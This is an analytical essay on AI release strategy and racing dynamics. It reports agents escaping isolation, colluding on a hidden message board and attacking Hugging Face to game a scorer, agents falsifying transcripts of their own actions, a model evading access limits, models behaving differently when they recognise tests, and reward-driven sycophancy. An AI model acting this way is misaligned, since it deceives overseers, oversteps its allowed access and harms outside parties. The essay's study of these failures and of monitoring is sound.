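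Supporters of open weights can reasonably answer the charge of self-interest by pointing out that a company's motives don't affect the copies it has already published. Anyone who downloaded Llama 3.1 can still run it under the same licence. When one publisher withdraws, another may see an advantage in taking its place, as DeepSeek and Moonshot did while Meta hesitated. But a hospital that chose Llama expecting a supply of better versions is still worse off than Zuckerberg's letter suggested it would be.

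### What Chinese developers still publish

Chinese start-ups were still publishing their leading models in 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 openly, and GLM-5.3, which nearly matches Mythos at cyber exploits, also has open weights. DeepSeek has published every model since R1 under the MIT licence, which lets companies run the models without paying DeepSeek. It earns most of its revenue by hosting the models for businesses.

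The larger companies are more selective. Alibaba publishes many smaller Qwen models but sells its flagship, Qwen4 Max, only as a service, as it did with earlier Max models. ByteDance, which runs the Doubao chatbot, has also generally kept its flagship models closed. Both companies can sell models through their existing large businesses, whereas a start-up may need free downloads to find users. If that explains the difference, a start-up that grows large enough could also decide to keep its flagship models closed.

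Liang's promise has softened slightly. In 2024, when an interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had both moved away from openness, he answered, "We will not change to closed source." In 2026 he told investors that DeepSeek was likely to keep its most advanced models open, and that openness was compatible with making money, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. By then the company was hoping to list on the stock market. He also expects America to keep its lead in ability for now, while China makes AI cheap for the rest of the world. A company in second place can win users and goodwill by publishing its weights, and it gives away little that the leader doesn't already have. DeepSeek has not yet had to decide whether to publish a model that is better than everyone else's.

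## Does public use teach developers how to make the next system safe?

In its 2025 safety statement, OpenAI sorted AI failures into human misuse, misaligned behaviour by the model, and disruption to society. Misaligned behaviour ranges from a chatbot flattering its users to an agent escaping its developer's control, so it helps to treat ordinary misbehaviour and loss of control separately.

OpenAI expects deployment to teach it about such failures. But deployment can mean opening a model to hundreds of millions of people, to selected partners, or only to the developer's own staff. A closed developer such as SSI could also learn from its staff's use of a model, so lessons that employees could have learned don't count against closed development. Lessons support selling to everyone only if a smaller group, such as 50 partners, could not have learned them.

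### Misuse by people

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming tool. It traced the activity to a group that it believes worked for the Chinese state, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had succeeded with a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work.

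Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it found them and warned victims and the authorities. It then improved the classifiers that detect cyberattacks and began building systems to detect automated attacks earlier.

Anthropic could not have learned all this from trusted partners, because hired testers can imitate spies but don't have a spy's targets, budget or patience. The investigation also found that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

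The case also gave Anthropic some idea of how quickly AI-assisted hacking was changing. In June 2025 it had found someone using Claude in computer break-ins that people still directed closely, and by September people were doing far less of the work. Iterative deployment relies on this kind of warning, but this one came only about three months ahead. Anthropic had expected such abilities to develop, but the speed stood out even to its investigators.

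What developers learn from misuse is therefore the best argument for broad access, but they learn only from the attackers they catch. Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude. Outsiders also have to take most of the details on trust. Anthropic's account first said the attack peaked at thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to say that the attack made thousands of requests at its peak, often several per second.

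Anthropic learned this lesson from attacks that harmed the organisations the group broke into. Anthropic itself asked why a company should keep releasing models that people can misuse on this scale. It answered that defenders need the same abilities, and that its own investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence. That is a good reason to give defenders a model. Anthropic later did so with Mythos, through Project Glasswing, without giving the model to everyone else.

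### Ordinary misbehaviour

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

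OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores that guide reinforcement learning, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting flattery.

Suppose, for example, that an honest answer gets 8 points on the main score and 5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. Training on the main score alone favours the honest answer. If user ratings make up 40 per cent of the total, the honest answer gets 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2, so training favours flattery. With these numbers, this happens whenever ratings count for more than a third of the total.

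OpenAI's automated tests had generally looked good before the launch. The small group of users who received the new version in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with other people's, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no test for it in its launch process. It launched the model on the basis of the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

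OpenAI concluded that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems that its tests miss. The public exposed the model's flattery within days, but a few testers can find a fault this noticeable. If one reply in 20 is plainly too flattering, a tester who reads 100 replies has a better than 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one. OpenAI's testers had noticed that something was wrong, and the company overruled them. The small public trial was misleading because it measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery.

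Public use also helped cause the fault, because the ratings came from customers. A closed laboratory would have no customer ratings to train on. It could make the same mistake with ratings from its own staff, but it would have less reason to please them.

Most of the changes OpenAI promised apply before a launch. It would test for sycophancy, let problems with a model's personality or reliability block a release, and give more weight to hands-on testers. It might also offer some versions to volunteers first, which suggests it thought a smaller group could catch many such faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a trial with volunteers would have exposed far fewer people to the flattering version.

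### Effects on society

OpenAI also learned from the GPT-4o episode that many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year earlier. No test could have shown this change in use. OpenAI had not made such advice a primary focus of its safety work, but said it would now give it more attention. The change made the model's flattery more dangerous, because a flattering answer can seriously harm a person in a mental health crisis.

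Test scores are a poor guide to a model's economic impact. Sutskever told Patel that the models' economic impact seemed to lag dramatically behind their test scores. A closed laboratory would have had only the scores, and might have expected far more disruption than occurred.

A limited trial could measure some social effects, such as whether a few thousand volunteers become emotionally dependent on a chatbot over six months. But wide use is the only way to learn what happens when most of a school's pupils use chatbots for homework, or when employers hire differently because of them.

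Public use reveals a system's social effects only as they happen. Restoring an older model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day, cannot restore the habits people had before they started confiding in a chatbot. Social effects can also take years to appear, and by then the developer may have replaced the model several times. Developers therefore learn from wide use what to worry about in their next system, but seldom early enough to protect the people who used the last one.

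### OpenAI's paused internal model

The clearest recent lessons about loss of control have come from inside laboratories. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, built to work unsupervised for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff who used the model under monitoring soon saw behaviour that the company's existing tests had not captured.

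When earlier models ran into a technical restriction, they stopped and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI told it to report its results only on the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit them on GitHub. The model got past the restrictions on outside access and submitted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants, including a run of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, had already seen the idea and used it. This improved several outside participants' benchmark scores and did no harm, but it shows that an internal model can affect people outside the company in ways its developer can't undo.

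OpenAI paused access, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and trained the model to keep following its instructions during long sessions. It also built a monitor that can pause the work and alert the user. The monitor reviews whole sequences of actions, because a sequence may be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access, and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published its account on 20 July.

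OpenAI wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", and it is good evidence that developers learn things from real work that they don't learn from tests. But no member of the public took part. SSI could give a model to its staff, watch it closely, pause it and repair it in the same way, and claim the same lesson for closed development. OpenAI can reply that internal use is the first stage of its method, and that a developer should widen access only after each stage has gone well. That rule is sensible, but it leaves open whether the later stages have to include the public before the developer reaches AGI.

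SSI would still learn less from its first stage. Its researchers number about 50 and do similar work, so they will use a model in fewer kinds of situations than OpenAI's much larger staff, which includes lawyers, salespeople and accountants. A closed laboratory could narrow this gap without releasing a public product by having a few hundred outsiders test the model under confidentiality agreements.

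### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published this encouraging account, it also discovered that its own agents had carried out the break-in at Hugging Face. The company had been testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. A research model that it never meant to release was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were supposed to work alone and offline found ways to reach each other and the internet.

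Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

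The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent came from those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed, but wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. They gained nothing from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the program did not check how answers were obtained. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Some agents refused to take part and wrote that the attack was unethical.

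OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were doing much the same, but the staff decided not to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, although its security leaders had not understood what the messages meant. By the next day, the agents had set up a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Public use would have provided more information, but OpenAI already had enough to act on.

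Public use would probably not have revealed the danger anyway, because customers use models with safeguards on and limits on how long they can reason. OpenAI ran the tests without its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it gave some agents far more time to reason than any product allowed. It later found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it during this test. The tests showed what the models might do without product safeguards and limits, but they also harmed Hugging Face.

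The case is a warning for SSI too, since keeping a model in the laboratory protects the public only if the laboratory can contain it. OpenAI had at least built tools for its customers and its own programmers, including monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it had not switched these monitors on for the tests. It estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A company with no customers needs such tools just as much but has less commercial reason to build them.

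OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the activity. The company is also training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

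### What Anthropic found in its own records

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that supplied the tests.

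The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then dismissed that possibility. It published malicious code that ran on 15 real computers. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic saw a possible sign that more advanced models behave better, but warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

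Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A developer needs a great many trials to see something that rare, but those trials don't have to involve the public. Anthropic already had the records but didn't look for such cases until 23 July, although the earliest dated from April. The office of US Representative Casar complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them.

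In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In a harsher assessment later, it admitted that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a test that resembles the incidents, with a faulty set-up and no legitimate solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents.

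### Why the lessons may not carry over

A developer can learn a lot about one model and still be wrong about the next, partly because models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts of tests and real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

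Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves in real use if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in one out of 100 real opportunities, and at the same rate in tests it doesn't recognise, but never in tests it does. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, its developer would measure a rate of one in 500, a fifth of the real rate. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found evidence of this effect in models that took fewer covert actions the more aware they were of being tested.

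Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake when it took the real world for a test and did things that would have been harmless only in a simulation. More realistic tests could worsen this confusion, because a model that often meets convincing simulations has more reason to think that a real company's website is simulated too. Developers therefore need models that behave acceptably whether or not they think they are being tested. Anthropic came close to saying this when it wrote that Mythos 5 had fallen short of ideal behaviour regardless of what it believed about its surroundings.

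Companies with customers have an advantage in building realistic tests. In late 2025 OpenAI researchers described testing new models by having them continue real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a study that measures how easily one can tell test transcripts from real use, and whether giving the testing program material from real deployments makes this harder. SSI has no such material from customers, and staff conversations would be a narrow substitute. Access to this material may be the strongest safety argument for having a product, although a few thousand varied users might supply enough of it.

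It is less clear how well tests of this kind predict behaviour after release. OpenAI wrote that its long-running model behaved more safely in use when it improved on tests built from real incidents, but the company published no figures. In a convincing study, a developer would record the expected rate of each fault before a launch, then publish the rate it saw. The main difficulty is that both rates would have to cover faults that nobody had thought of when they wrote the tests.

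New training methods can also introduce faults that earlier models never had. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams through an approved tool, because teams finish large tasks faster. OpenAI thinks some agents generalised from this and looked for partners even without the tool. In one training run that contributed to the Hugging Face model, serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on. Years of experience with chatbots that worked alone would have given little warning of this behaviour.

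OpenAI's long-running model also supports the worry that some failures appear only once a model is capable enough. The model took an hour to find a way past its restrictions. Developers couldn't tell from its predecessors' good record whether those models would have gone further if they could, and a public release would only have added more examples of good behaviour. They can get some evidence by deliberately giving a model an opportunity to break the rules, provided the setting really is secure.

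One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. OpenAI could learn from it because the agents had left so much evidence, including written reasoning that openly discussed their plans. But that record was not entirely reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it saw had altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people. A model that was trying to fool people, and was better at it, could hide the evidence its developer would need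 to learn from an attack.

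## Does releasing a model speed up the race?

A developer's rivals also learn from its releases. If what they learn speeds up AI progress, the developer may gain safety lessons from its product but have less time to apply them.

A release can speed up the race in two ways, and either can happen without the other. It may make the best systems improve faster, which leaves everyone less time for safety work. Or it may help trailing companies catch up, which makes it harder for the leader to stop and fix a problem.

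### What rivals gain from a release

A release shows competitors that an idea works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning and kept the training method secret, but it published graphs showing that scores rose with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Four months later DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 on many tests. Mark Chen of OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek may have been working on those ideas already, but after o1's release it could spend money on them with less risk that they wouldn't work.

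A popular product also attracts money, both to the company that sells it and to others. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion in the financial year that ended two months after ChatGPT's launch to $47.5 billion in the next, and many of the buyers were OpenAI's competitors.

Published methods save rivals even more work. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT on it the following year. After DeepSeek explained how it had trained R1, a group at Berkeley reproduced part of the method on a small arithmetic game for about $30 in computing costs.

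Competitors can also train their models on a product's answers, a practice called distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats this as one form of "drafting", a cycling term for saving effort by riding behind the leader. Chinese companies also benefit by buying training data more cheaply a few months later, hearing about promising techniques and sometimes stealing secrets.

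The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which on its own should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese laboratories make up about half of that gap through distillation, though it had little evidence for this.

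Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect bulk collection of their outputs. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But when a model writes software on a customer's computer, the customer can still see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and a rival can train on that.

Imitation mostly narrows the gap between companies, because a follower that depends on copying has nothing left to copy once it catches up. Revenue from a successful product is more likely to speed up progress at the frontier.

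### What secrecy can do

People may also race against a rival whose progress they cannot see. American and British scientists built the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would get one first. In late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found that the Germans were nowhere near building one, but by then the Allied project was close to success and it continued. A rival that knows nothing about SSI's progress could likewise overestimate it. Released products reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models internal for months, according to ChinaTalk.

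Companies can know just as little about each other's precautions. OpenAI wrote in November that it increasingly makes major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company that suspects its rivals of skipping precautions has more reason to do the same.

Secrecy can also make change more sudden for everyone else. If a company keeps three generations of a model private and releases the fourth, society has to adjust to four generations of change at once. OpenAI chose wide release partly to let the public get used to AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

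OpenAI also argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that if chips keep improving while developers hold back, whoever starts later will have far more computing power and may advance suddenly. The company therefore expected that reaching AGI sooner would make the transition slower. This is a reason to build systems early, but not to sell them, because a closed laboratory can use the latest chips too. The argument also relies on the supply of chips being independent of AI products, but Nvidia's revenue after ChatGPT suggests that it isn't.

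### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of teams competing to create the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

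The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. Differences in capability usually outweigh that gain if µ is large, but it can easily decide the race if µ is small. Armstrong and his colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

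Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2, e is 1, and both teams' capabilities are public. One has a capability of 1.5 and the other 1.1. The weaker team gets nothing by losing, so it would give up all its precautions if that were enough to win, which would give it a score of 1.1. The stronger team has to match this score, so its safety level can be at most 0.4. It wins, with a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4, the stronger one could take every precaution and still win. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in capability between the top two teams divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent.

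If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks that strong teams can avoid. In this example, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, and the average chance of disaster falls to 33 per cent.

If neither team knows even its own capability, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance by half a point, but it also adds one point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss cancel, so both teams stay completely safe. This result is fragile, since with µ at 1.5 the risk of disaster would be 25 per cent.

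The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about teams' capabilities usually increases the danger. The risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. But making capabilities public can be safer than keeping them private when enmity between teams (e) is low and capability matters little (low µ). For example, with two teams and both µ and e at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if they are private.

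Rivals learn roughly how capable a developer is from a product launch, so a launch moves the industry towards the table's last column. For two hostile teams, that move adds about eight percentage points to the risk. By comparison, adding three more teams raises the risk by 25 points, and halving the teams' enmity lowers it by 19. The calculation supports only a modest objection to release. It also cannot show whether secrecy creates danger by leading rivals to overestimate each other, because it assumes that teams may lack information but know the odds and never hold false beliefs.

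### Where the calculation departs from today's companies

AI companies do not compete for a single prize. OpenAI and Anthropic both earn money from customers, and either can lose the lead and regain it a few months later, so the company behind has less reason to take extreme risks. Altman and Brockman wrote in November that they wanted many companies to succeed, not just one. But if the first system able to improve itself gave its owner a permanent lead, the last stage of the race would be much closer to the single-prize race in the calculation.

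A company in fifth place can cause harm, although in the calculation only the winner can cause a disaster. The attack on Hugging Face showed that such a company can cause harm without releasing a model.

Safety precautions do not always slow a developer down, either. A customer may prefer a reliable model, though some precautions do lose sales, as Anthropic's strict biology filters have. The teams in the calculation also know exactly how much risk each precaution removes, while AI companies disagree even about how large the risk is.

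The most important difference for a decision about release is that each team's capability is fixed, so learning about a leader can make a rival more reckless but not more capable. DeepSeek, by contrast, could build on published methods and on evidence that a new kind of model was possible.

### How openness narrows a lead

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped create the race model, took up that problem in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He mainly considered developers who publish their code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as they can. He argued that if everyone has the same algorithms, companies will differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the frontier when someone builds a superintelligence.

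A close race could keep the leader from pausing. Bostrom imagined a developer that needs six months to design and test a way of controlling an AI after the rest of the system works. It could do this and still finish first if it had a one-year lead, but with a three-month lead it would fall behind a less careful competitor. A close race could also rule out safety methods that reduce performance. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a company with a large lead could use it and stay ahead.

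Having more competitors also makes it more likely that one will proceed without safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *should ai be open* describes a hypothetical Dr Amoral, who downloads a more careful scientist's published work and switches on a superintelligence.

Bostrom favoured openness about safety methods and goals. He expected more openness in general to benefit society in the short and medium term, and to reduce the chance that one small group would control advanced AI. He did not expect small increases in openness to speed up AI development very much, and was more worried about how openness would affect leading developers' advantage over their rivals.

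His argument applies most directly to companies that publish their weights and methods. Hosted products reveal less, but they still let rivals see how well an idea works and copy the model's answers. SSI avoids both kinds of release. But a long lead only helps safety if the company uses it for safety, and a secretive company can use it to go faster without anyone outside noticing.

### After ChatGPT and R1

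Google's response to ChatGPT resembles the race model in some ways. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but had not opened it freely to the public. In December 2022 its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because of the risk to its reputation, CNBC reported. The New York Times reported that month that managers had declared a "code red", and in January that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing AI, according to an internal presentation. Google opened a chatbot called Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023.

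After ChatGPT launched, Google clearly released a product sooner, and with less caution, than it had planned. It is harder to tell whether the launch also sped up progress at the frontier. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, its next big advance, in August 2022, three months before the launch, so the extra investment that followed could have affected only later models.

On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek published R1, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors feared that cheaper methods would reduce demand for chips. Altman said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI released its o3-mini reasoning model on 31 January, but Altman had said before R1 appeared that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away. Alibaba also launched a new model during the Lunar New Year holiday. Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon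 together planned more than $300 billion of investment for 2025, some of it announced before R1. The release therefore did not make big companies spend less, but it is hard to show that it made them spend more.

Neither case has a proper comparison. Measuring ChatGPT's effect would require knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had kept it private. Anthropic had trained Claude by the spring of 2022 and Google had LaMDA, so another company might have started a similar scramble within a year. GPT-3 is a partial comparison, because OpenAI sold access to it from 2020 without causing a code red at Google. This suggests that a mass-market product matters more than release itself, though GPT-3 was also a weaker model.

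Mythos is another rough test. If holding a model back slows imitators, Chinese companies should have taken longer than usual to match it. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits by October, about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model. ChinaTalk estimates China's usual delay at about nine months, after allowing for the time American models spend in internal use. I therefore see no sign that holding Mythos back slowed anyone, but this is only one model and one ability.

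Companies' internal use of their models may now affect the pace of AI development more than release does. According to Tech Trenches, METR's evaluators worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and reported that AI ability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought about 80 per cent of the increase probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate closely. If it is roughly right, a company could keep every model private and still accelerate, provided it could pay for the computing.

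### Proposals to slow down together

If each company hurries because the others do, they could agree to slow down. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, according to Scientific American. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI, and that the United States work with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

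In his November essay, Amodei wanted American law to slow the process by which AI models help to build their successors. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and an agency could extend the wait. Governments could also block the training or use of models that passed certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety. But he rejected a full pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

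Without waiting for a law, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January and adopted an experimental 14-day version of the waiting period, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It also moved dozens of engineers from improving models' abilities to safety, security and compliance work, with more than 100 other staff to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, so the company expected to make up part of the lost time.

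Altman and Brockman published their statement a few hours later. They wanted AI developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to raise those limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference between the plans is that OpenAI relied on an agreement among laboratories and Amodei on the law.

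Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that OpenAI did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI. Much of the progress in AI since o1 has come from that kind of reasoning.

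### Self-interest and promises nobody can check

Some critics object to a leading developer proposing a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing was dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed a slowdown. He didn't think the industry should police itself. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the leader's position. Tech Trenches adds that a newly listed company with $81 billion from its share sale can easily afford tests and waiting periods, while a smaller laboratory trying to reach the frontier cannot.

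That suspicion fits the proposed law better than it fits the delay, because a leader that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay in its share prospectus in October, and warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. Tech Trenches, though scornful of the essay, believes that Anthropic did delay something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It is more sceptical about the 14-day rule. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides which research counts. The company has not promised to publish a record of how it uses each new model during the two weeks.

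Anthropic's two promises may achieve little even if it keeps them. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI developers to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thought Amodei was offering to slow to 85. Häggström assumed that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, which he considered optimistic. The rule would add 14 days for each generation, or 12 weeks in total.

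Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the delays with their own model of AI progress. The figures are medians of very wide ranges:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

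They estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although they think this estimate is slightly too low. Most of the six weeks is not lost because research continues while the company waits to start training. The waiting period has a larger effect because it keeps the newest model out of that research.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than America's lead over China, so the two countries would need a deal. ChinaTalk is more hopeful about America acting alone, because Chinese companies have less to copy when American ones slow down. If American developers held each model back for another six months, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Both could be right, since a leading country can wait a few months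 alone without losing its lead, but not a decade.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, the race is the obstacle to pausing, and an agreement could remove that obstacle. If he wouldn't, he has other reasons to keep building.

### How the routes would fare

Companies that sell hosted access would find a shared slowdown easiest to accept. They could keep selling their existing models, and would lose fewer customers during a delay if their competitors were delayed too. But Anthropic's voluntary rule restricts only Anthropic. If Anthropic started selling a new model the day training ended, a rival's engineers could use it in their research while Anthropic's own engineers had to wait. A legal waiting period would need to cover customers as well, and the seller would have to detect and block such use. Restricted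 release would make that simpler, since the developer would know who its users were.

Open weights are hard to reconcile with waiting periods, because once a company has published a model, nobody can stop others from immediately using it for AI research. The developer would have to withhold the weights until the waiting period ended. If a government later lowered a threshold, it could not recall the copies already released. Amodei's law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so it would not cover most publishers of open weights at first. As progress at the frontier slowed and these publishers caught up, the rules would cover more of them, but those outside American law would be covered only through an international agreement.

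SSI could gain more from an agreement than anyone else, because its founders have not published how they would respond if a rival were about to finish first. A credible limit on everyone would give them time for their last safety checks. But a rule that covered only released models would not affect SSI, so other developers would have little reason to accept it unless it also covered training and internal use. The 14-day waiting period starts when a model's training ends, so it would be particularly hard to apply to the AI Sutskever has described, which would keep learning after its release and might never finish training.

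## Can weights be published safely once models are dangerous?

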